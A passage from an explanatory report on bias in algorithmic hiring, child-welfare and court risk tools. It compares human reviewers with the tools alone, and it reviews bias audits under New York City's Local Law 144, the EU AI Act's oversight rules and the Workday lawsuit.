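Recruiters used the AI's list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695. The measure of bias is the impact ratio of women to men, calculated from everyone with a CV online. The table gives monthly averages.

| Who chose the candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone (top picks) | 0.699 |
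| Recruiters alone | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the AI's list, all candidates | 0.854 |
| Recruiters who used the AI's list, candidates taken from it | 0.791 |
| Recruiters who used the AI's list, candidates they found afterwards | 0.876 |

The figure for the AI alone is hypothetical. It assumes that, for each job, Jobindex had automatically contacted as many people from the top of the list as the recruiter contacted. If equal numbers of men and women had CVs online, the AI alone would contact 70 women for every 100 men, recruiters alone would contact 81, and recruiters using the list would contact 85.

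Recruiters did more than pass on the AI's choices. In the jobs where they used the list, the AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, and the candidates they took from the list had one of 0.791. Judging from the last three ratios in the table, only about a quarter of the people they contacted came from the list, so their own searches had more influence on the result.

It is less clear that the list helped the recruiters. They chose when to use it, often based on a job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the two sets of jobs may have differed from the start. The program made a list for every job, even when the recruiter skipped it. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.699 over all jobs and 0.710 where recruiters used the list, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The program's own picks therefore differed by about 0.03 between the two sets of jobs. The recruiters' apparent gain from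 using the list is only 0.04, so most of it may come from the jobs themselves.

Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the AI's list first had a good influence on the later searches, although they couldn't establish how. Another possible explanation is the mix of candidates left to find. Suppose 60 men and 60 women suit a job, and the AI lists 40 of the men and 25 of the women. That leaves 20 men and 35 women, so a recruiter who looks for new names and ignores gender will find more women than men.

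The recruiters couldn't see candidates' names, photographs or gender in the search results, because Jobindex had hidden them in September 2021, but they may still have guessed some candidates' gender from their careers. Kaya and Bogers think the AI may have learned its bias from earlier choices, made when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Jobindex had already taken this step against bias, so recruiters elsewhere might do worse.

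A larger problem is that the ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, not with everyone who could do the job. Men account for 81 percent of the CVs in Jobindex's electrician category. A recruiter who contacted electricians in that proportion would contact 19 women for every 81 men. In a database with equal numbers of men and women, the ratio would be 0.23, even though the recruiter had treated all electricians alike.

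Kaya and Bogers also calculated ratios within each job category, which is a fairer comparison. The ratio for electricians was 0.59, so recruiters contacted female electricians much less often than male ones. In childcare, where 64 percent of the CVs are from women, it was 0.73. The ratio favored women in only 13 of the 87 categories, including executive management and board positions, at 1.39. These figures don't separate the jobs where recruiters used the AI from those where they didn't, and people in the same category can still differ in skill and experience.

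Users had stated their gender on only about 41 percent of the CVs. The researchers inferred it from first names for another 36 percent and left the rest unknown. This probably matters little, since the trends were the same when they used only the stated genders. It matters more that Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only author with access to the data. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the study measures only who heard about a job.

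### Call workers in Allegheny County

The child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, the tool calculates a risk score from administrative records, and a call worker decides whether to investigate the family. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also be intrusive and traumatic, so a higher selection rate is not simply an advantage here.

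*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The table gives the percentage of reported children whom the agency investigated, and the percentage it would have investigated under the tool alone, in cases where workers had a choice. The figures come from the researchers' later, corrected analysis.

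| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |

The figures for the tool alone assume that the agency would investigate every child with a high score and no others. Compared with those figures, the workers removed more than half of the gap. But the gap was 7.8 points before the agency adopted the tool, so the workers mainly prevented the tool from widening it.

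The correction came after the county disputed the researchers' data in April 2022. The county said that it used a different dataset and different rules for excluding cases, and that one of the researchers' identification codes could cover several children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published an *Extended Analysis* within days of receiving new data, which reduced the number of children from 51,750 to 35,697. The original analysis had found gaps of 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for workers with the tool, and the main result still held after the correction. The new data no longer showed the increase of about 10 points in the investigation rate that had appeared to follow the tool's introduction.

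The researchers also withdrew a claim about accuracy. They had first found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children, and workers with the tool for 46.5 percent. The new figures were 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for the workers. A coin toss would be right half the time, so these figures are poor evidence that either the tool or the workers had skill. Stapleton and colleagues add that an investigation can itself change the outcome that the tool predicts, and that the workers weren't trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

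These figures don't fit careless overrides well, although such overrides could also have narrowed the gap, as in the earlier example of random reversals. If workers had always followed the tool, they would have investigated half of the white children. Random reversals would have left that share at about half, but workers investigated 43 percent.

A technical fault provides better evidence that the workers had reasons for their overrides. For a time, the tool displayed some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Random overrides would have rejected correct and incorrect scores equally often. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, more of the families under investigation received services after the agency introduced the tool. That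 comparison is weaker evidence, because other things at the agency may have changed too.

In interviews with Cheng and colleagues, the workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limits. A 2022 post by GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, describes one worker considering a report about a one-year-old. A relative had said that the house was filthy and that the parents were using cocaine and had left the child unsupervised. The parents' records showed past drug problems. But a visitor from the agency had found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year and was at home full-time, and a father who had a job but said he was using drugs again. A score calculated from old records could miss most of this. People may describe their own decisions flatteringly, but the evidence from the incorrect scores supports what the workers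 said.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a stronger test of a similar tool in a Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly chose which of 4,681 children's scores staff could see. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning, read out the new reports and all had to agree on whether to investigate. For about half of the families, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of entering foster care within two years.

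The score depended mainly on the household's past contact with the agency. It did not use race or the allegation that the team had just heard. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse could get a low score, even though state law required an investigation. The researchers therefore trained the workers not to rely on the score alone.

When teams worked without the tool, the investigation rate among children with below-median scores was 60 percentage points higher for Black children than for other children. When teams used the tool, the two rates were about the same. So the tool helped to correct a disparity in people's decisions, the opposite of what happened in Allegheny.

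The sample included only 170 Black children, however, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all Black children, investigations fell by 13 points, but this estimate is imprecise. The result is promising, but one county with a small Black population is a weak basis for predicting the effect elsewhere.

The trial's main strength is that Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with hospital records, which neither the tool nor the teams produced. Children whose scores the teams could see had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, with stronger statistical support (p = 0.046). The researchers found no sign that low-scoring Black children suffered more harm when teams investigated them less, but the sample was too small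 to rule this out.

They also estimated that differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income were 50 to 80 percent smaller, but none of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to a problem with a statistical command.

Teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so obeying the score does not explain these results. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool also did better on both child safety and equal treatment than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the tool decide was legally and practically impossible.

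### Judges and risk scores

Kentucky judges decide whether a defendant must pay bail to leave jail before trial. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes the risk score that the state used from March 2011, which was based on 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a defendant got 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending and 2 points for having no verified local address. Officials told the judge whether the total meant low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 to 24).

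In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, but judges could still require it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that decisions to set no money bail rose by 50 percent for these defendants. The recommendation itself increased these decisions by 30 to 40 percent among defendants near the high-risk cutoff.

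Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had avoided money bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so even if judges had always followed the recommendation, the rates for all Black and white defendants would have differed by 3.3 points. The actual difference was 9.3 points.

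Most of this difference arose between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants. Adjusting for differences between judges reduced the racial difference in the recommendation's effect by three quarters, and the remainder could have been due to chance. An auditor who checked each judge separately might therefore find little wrong while the statewide gap grew. These racial comparisons come from a 2023 draft, and the 2025 version focuses on the recommendation's overall effect.

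Virginia courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to divert low-risk offenders from jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders on either side of the cut-off score. Those who just qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the system recommended for diversion.

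The researchers found no evidence that the scores changed the racial gap in sentencing statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. The gap widened in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores. The score didn't include race, but risk scores often include proxies for it, such as employment and past convictions. Judges in these courts also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

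Judges' discretion did protect young defendants. Young people had high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable evidence that following the scores more strictly would have removed the racial gap. The 2024 journal version of their paper reports no detectable improvement in public safety from the judges' use of the scores.

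### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. The Allegheny workers did better than the tool alone, but the racial gap was almost the same as before the tool was introduced. The Colorado trial compared people with and without a tool, so it can show that the tool helped people, but not that people corrected the tool's mistakes. The claim that human review reduces bias is therefore ambiguous unless it includes the comparison.

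Reviewers are more likely to correct a program if they know something that the program leaves out. The Colorado teams had heard the current allegation, and the Allegheny workers could see details of a family's present life, but the professionals in Gaudeul's experiment saw the same six characteristics as the generic program. No study here randomly gave extra information to some reviewers and not others. The incorrect scores in Allegheny are the closest thing to a test of this explanation, and they support it. Judges also knew more about each defendant than the score contained, but reviewers don't always use extra information fairly.

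Expertise is a weaker explanation. The judges were professionals, but so were Gaudeul's participants, who did no better than chance. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variation in the women-to-men ratio. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good, an effect Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel". The experiment concerned work quality rather than bias, but it is a reason not to assume that senior staff make the best reviewers.

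More time might help people make fairer choices. When Jobindex's recruiters worked without the AI, the ratio was 0.687 for the candidates they saw in search results, 0.693 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention made the choices fairer, but nobody randomly varied how much time the recruiters spent. Time can't be the whole explanation, because Colorado's teams and Kentucky's judges both decided within minutes, and the tool in Colorado did not significantly change how long the teams talked.

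The recruiters could also search beyond the AI's list, whereas Wilson's participants had to choose from five people. Within the same jobs, the recruiters' later searches produced a higher ratio than their choices from the list, so a different mix of jobs can't explain the difference. The pool of candidates left to find might explain it. Jobindex could learn more by showing the list for only a random half of its jobs.

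In Colorado, seeing the score reduced disparities more in larger teams, which fits Isele's argument for having several people review a decision. The researchers didn't assign team sizes at random, though, so larger teams may have differed in other ways. The laboratory participants all worked alone.

The best-tested explanation is that reviewers respond to the blame they could face for being wrong. A judge who releases someone without bail may be publicly blamed if that person commits a crime. As McKay points out, nobody can observe the opposite mistake, because a defendant in jail has no chance to show that release would have been safe. Albright reasoned that if recommendations only informed judges, the 2011 law should have changed little, since judges could already see the risk levels. If recommendations also let judges share the blame, leniency should rise. It did, by about 15 percentage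 points even for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges already knew to be low risk.

This test explains why judges became more lenient, but not why white defendants gained more. One guess is that judges with many Black defendants expected the recommendation to protect them less from blame. These judges may also have differed in other ways, such as working in cities. The law also gave judges little reason to keep following the recommendation. According to The Intercept (2020), they faced no penalty for ignoring the scores and drifted back towards their old habits.

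People followed advice much more closely in Wilson's laboratory than in Virginia's courts. One likely reason is that Wilson's qualified candidates were equally good by design, whereas defendants differ in ways that can justify departing from the advice. But real employers also choose between nearly equal candidates, and the laboratory result may predict those choices better than the court result does. Jobindex's averages can't show whether it does, because they combine close choices with easy ones.

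## Audits of deployed systems and the laws behind them

Few companies open their records to researchers as Jobindex did, so job applicants and regulators mostly have to rely on bias audits, which are structured tests of how a system's results differ between groups. An audit's result depends heavily on which decisions the auditor adds together and which people they leave out.

### How an auditor measures the gap

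An outsider can audit a system by feeding it test cases, as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did with photographs of faces. If the company cooperates, an auditor can use records of real people instead. For a hiring tool, the auditor usually works like this:

1. Choose a decision to examine, such as whether the tool recommends an applicant, and collect the records for some period.
2. Sort the applicants by race, sex or both, normally from what they reported about themselves.
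3. Calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio.
4. Test whether chance could explain the gap.

A common test for the last step is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the tool treats both groups alike, a gap large enough to put z beyond 1.96 in either direction occurs only about 5 percent of the time.

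Suppose a tool recommends 120 of 200 White applicants and 22 of 50 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60 and 44 percent, the impact ratio is 0.73 and the z-score is 2.04, so the gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance. With half as many people in each group and the same rates, the ratio is still 0.73 but the z-score falls to 1.44, and the auditor can no longer rule out chance. Auditors therefore like to pool the records of several jobs or employers to get larger numbers, but pooling can also hide a real gap.

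### Clean averages at pymetrics

The company pymetrics screened job applicants with online games instead of résumés. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a given job from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended applicants whose gameplay scored above 0.5.

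*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million applications that these models scored between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the results.

Pymetrics had tried to prevent bias by adjusting each model during training. In a study the company paid for, Christo Wilson and other outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that it had constrained them to avoid large gaps between groups. The company's own researchers later reported that no group's overall selection rate was low enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled all the applications, but they found adverse impact in some positions when they looked at each one separately. They counted adverse impact only where the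 impact ratio was below the four-fifths threshold and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
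| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |

The 10.6 percent is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants. Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some gaps by chance, so the researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5 percent. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions. If every racial group had been recommended for the flagged positions at the rate of the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have been recommended.

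An invented example shows how the pooled figures can look acceptable. An employer uses the tool for two jobs, and 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Sales | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Both pooled | 100 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.91 |

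The pooled ratio is almost the same as the one at pymetrics. But a Black applicant for an analyst job doesn't benefit when the tool favors other people applying for sales jobs.

Pooling applicants across jobs can hide a gap that exists in every job. Suppose the tool recommends 80 percent of White and 60 percent of Black applicants for an easy job, and 40 and 30 percent for a hard one. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.75 for each job. If 180 of 200 Black applicants apply for the easy job, while White applicants divide evenly between the two, the tool recommends 57 percent of Black and 60 percent of White applicants overall, a ratio of 0.95. Pooling can also create a gap where no single job has one, as in the example of Jobindex's electricians.

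At pymetrics, grouping positions into broad occupations still obscured adverse impact in individual positions. Black applicants' impact ratio was 0.87 for management and 0.81 for computing and mathematics, although 15 and 17 percent of the positions in those categories showed adverse impact. Combining race with gender produced worse results for Black women, with nearly 44 percent of their applications going to positions that had an adverse impact on them. Part of the increase may come from the method, since comparing more groups is likely to produce a higher top rate to measure the others against.

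About 60 percent of the applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues excluded them, along with positions where fewer than 30 people in a group had reported it, and therefore expect that they undercounted the adverse impact. They are surely right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who did not report their race got different results from those who did.

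These results show that adjusting a model in training doesn't guarantee equal outcomes once people use it. The adjustment may still have helped, but nobody scored the same applicants with unadjusted models to check. One possible reason for the remaining gaps is that the people in the training data played differently from those who later applied. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone did the job, so they can't say whether a fairer model would have chosen equally good staff. Under US law, adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer but does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

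Human review could do little to close the gaps because the average position received 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at anyone the tool didn't recommend. Recruiters in this arrangement can turn down people the tool recommends, but they seldom see those it unfairly rejects.

### One vendor, many rejections

Pymetrics kept game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company, so a person who applied to several employers did not necessarily get a fresh judgement from each. Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10 percent from all four. Among those who applied for ten, they rejected 4 percent from all ten. At the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, independent decisions would reject about 3 percent of people from all four positions and about 1 in 6,000 from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison,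 using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more repeated rejections than chance would produce.

They contrast this with an experiment by Kline and colleagues that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. There, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies decided independently. The comparison is suggestive, but the researchers had made Kline's applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and ten employers may each reject a weak candidate independently. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent is about 20 people.

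In a simulation, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so nobody was shut out completely. But applicants who chose among related jobs would need to apply for 25 positions, rather than 10, to be 99.9 percent sure of at least one recommendation. An audit of a single employer can't detect this problem, because doing so requires comparing the same person's results at several companies.

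### What New York City requires

New York was the first city to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses an automated tool to assess candidates must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool to assess them. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will consider, and let candidates ask for an alternative process or an accommodation.

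New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023 through its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers for employers, an audit must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 to publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

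Many tools also fall outside the law, which covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city applies this phrase only when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can therefore argue that it needs no audit because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, however, people who were free to choose still followed severely biased advice at least 85 percent of the time, which makes this a doubtful basis for an exemption. The law also exempts tools that search for people who haven't applied, so it would not cover a system like the one at Jobindex.

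For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. But few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 14 of them men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

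The city lets several employers combine their records for one audit, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. This kind of pooling concealed the gaps at pymetrics. An employer may rely on a combined audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

### What 116 published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. The city keeps no central list, so they spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had an audit among these. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring.

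Of the 116 audits, 53 percent reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Some were probably due to chance, since an audit can compare 14 combinations of race and sex and the city sets no standard for statistical significance. Still, employers ought to look into such results, and the law did not require any of them to do so.

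Auditors divide each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio can be above 1. Yet 54 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate.

Missing data caused more trouble. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city doesn't let auditors infer the missing information, as Kaya and Bogers did from first names at Jobindex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the unknown applicants could make. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between

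s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

If a tool selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and 55 percent of White applicants, the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate is 0.91. If the race of another 100 applicants is unknown, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent, and the ratio anywhere from 0.45 to 1.36. The lower figures assume that all the unknown applicants are Black and that the tool rejected them all. The higher figures assume that they are all Black and that the tool selected them all.

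By this method, 70 percent of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, and the proportion falls to 28 percent if the unknown applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. These figures don't measure how many tools are biased, but they show that whether a ratio reaches 0.8 can depend on which applicants answered a question about race.

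When an auditor has too few real records for a statistically meaningful result, the law permits "test data", but the city has set no requirements for it. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. In one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group, so that audit could not show whether the tool the employer bought was biased. Another audit used data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

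The researchers also suspect that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. The law may allow this, but an applicant reading JetBlue's audit can't tell how much of it concerns people who applied to JetBlue.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, calculations at the cut-off scores employers actually use, and a range for each ratio to account for missing data. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to examine each position separately, but many positions have too few applicants for a reliable test. At pymetrics, fewer than half of the positions had enough data on Black applicants. An auditor could reasonably publish separate results for positions with enough data and, for the rest, pool only similar jobs.

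### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Most employers in the city have published nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether these employers are breaking the law, because they may have ignored their duties or may have decided that their tools don't fall under the definition. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "null compliance". An employer with a bad result has a good reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published audits may be unusually favourable. Of the 386 ratios that Wright's team collected, 96 percent were above 0.8.

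New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that DCWP found one case of non-compliance when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, where operators misrouted 75 percent of the calls about hiring tools. DCWP had relied on complaints to find violations, so misrouted calls cut into its main source of information.

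The 17 cases concern possible failures to follow the audit rules, not discrimination. DCWP can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also reports. DCI conducts bias audits, so it has a commercial interest in telling employers to expect stricter enforcement.

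Nobody has shown that the law reduced bias in hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from both 2023 and 2024 for 13 employers or vendors but couldn't interpret the differences between the two years, because the reports seldom made clear whether the tool had stayed the same. Some employers had also replaced the first year's audit with the second at the same web address.

### What the EU will require

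New York requires employers to measure bias but not to correct it. Companies must correct bias under the EU's AI Act, although the Act doesn't provide a formula for measuring it. The Act classifies systems that screen job applicants as high-risk, so more duties apply to them.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, so a developer who trained a model on job applications in London would have to consider whether it suits employers in Lisbon.

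A complete and accurate record of prejudiced decisions would still reflect the prejudice. Examining the data for bias, as the article requires, should reveal this, but the article doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable.

The Act eases the problem of missing data by letting developers process sensitive information such as ethnicity, with safeguards, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a recent package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the legal basis for some of this processing.

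Article 14 concerns human oversight. A developer must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system

Another article requires the employer or agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions are sensible, and the professionals in Gaudeul's study lacked some of them, since they could override a program but rarely learned whether they had been right to. However, the Act sets no minimum number of biased recommendations that a reviewer must catch for oversight to count as effective.

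These duties do not yet apply to hiring systems. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, a statement on the political agreement, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for employment, education, migration and several other areas. Systems built into products such as lifts and toys have until August 2028. *Sprejet digitalni omnibus za umetno inteligenco*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the EU has formally adopted the amendments and published them in its Official Journal. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2027 date is now in Article 113 of the Act.

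### Whether a duty of human oversight does harm

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like Article 14 can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee an algorithm effectively. Green thinks the evidence suggests people can't. If so, the promise of oversight gives the public a false sense of security and lets officials adopt flawed tools that they couldn't otherwise defend.

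A county might want to buy a program with a known racial gap in its risk scores. If critics object, officials can promise that a caseworker will check every score, and the county can then buy the program without anyone fixing the gap. If a family later suffers, the vendor can point to the caseworker's decision, and the caseworker can point to the high score.

Green would replace this promise with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would answer Powles and Nissenbaum's complaint that efforts to fix bias distract people from asking whether anyone should build the system.

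Research on real agencies gives some support to the other side. Call workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong, so people can sometimes provide the oversight that Green doubts they can. The fault is also a reason to keep a duty of oversight, because it appeared while the tool was in use and no one approving the tool beforehand could have been sure of predicting it. They also could not have known about the clean house and the sober mother that one Allegheny worker took into account. Families and job applicants need someone who can consider new facts and reverse a decision.

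Green's proposal would still allow human oversight where evidence supports it, so legislators could keep the duty to provide oversight but refuse to accept it as an excuse for a biased tool. They could ask an agency to test its reviewers by mixing 100 wrong recommendations with 100 right ones. Reviewers who reversed 40 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones would be showing some ability to tell them apart. If they reversed 20 of each, their overrides would be no better than chance. The rest of Green's plan would be harder to apply to private employers, since voters are unlikely to review every company's choice of hiring software. A regulator might have to review it instead.

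### The case against Workday

US courts may decide who is responsible when a tool and a recruiter both contribute to a hiring decision. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, which includes features that compare résumés with job postings. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, saying that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 positions. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, Mobley alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability, and four other applicants over 40 have joined the case. The 2025 order let other older applicants join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

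Workday has tried several times to end the case. HR Dive reports that the company argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law did not support the applicants' claims, but the court let them continue. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed further claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability or illness. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

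On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse the applicants permission to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday argues that it is a software vendor and that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's responsibility job by job. The company also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people.

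The first argument is close to what Green feared, because it uses the recruiters' involvement to shift responsibility away from the vendor. It may still be correct for many of these applicants. A recruiter who never switched the feature on can't have followed its advice, and Workday says that only 112 of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled such a feature. Workday adds that applicants described the same rejection or silence from employers that had enabled one and employers that hadn't. That is weak evidence that the tools are fair, since most job applications end that way with or without AI.

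Missing data may affect this case too. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because it is missing from the records the company had to hand over. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and her rulings will affect whether the applicants can present evidence about the tools across hundreds of employers or must argue about one job at a time.

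## Case reports of awareness campaigns

People who run awareness campaigns can only persuade, whereas New York City can fine an employer that skips a bias audit. Campaigners publicize a bias and hope that developers will correct it, that the public will demand a correction, or that staff who use AI will watch it more carefully. Companies regularly update their products, so a change that follows a campaign may have had another cause. The best check is to compare the organizations a campaign targeted with similar ones that were not targeted, and researchers have done something close to this for facial analysis.

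### Gender Shades and the companies it named

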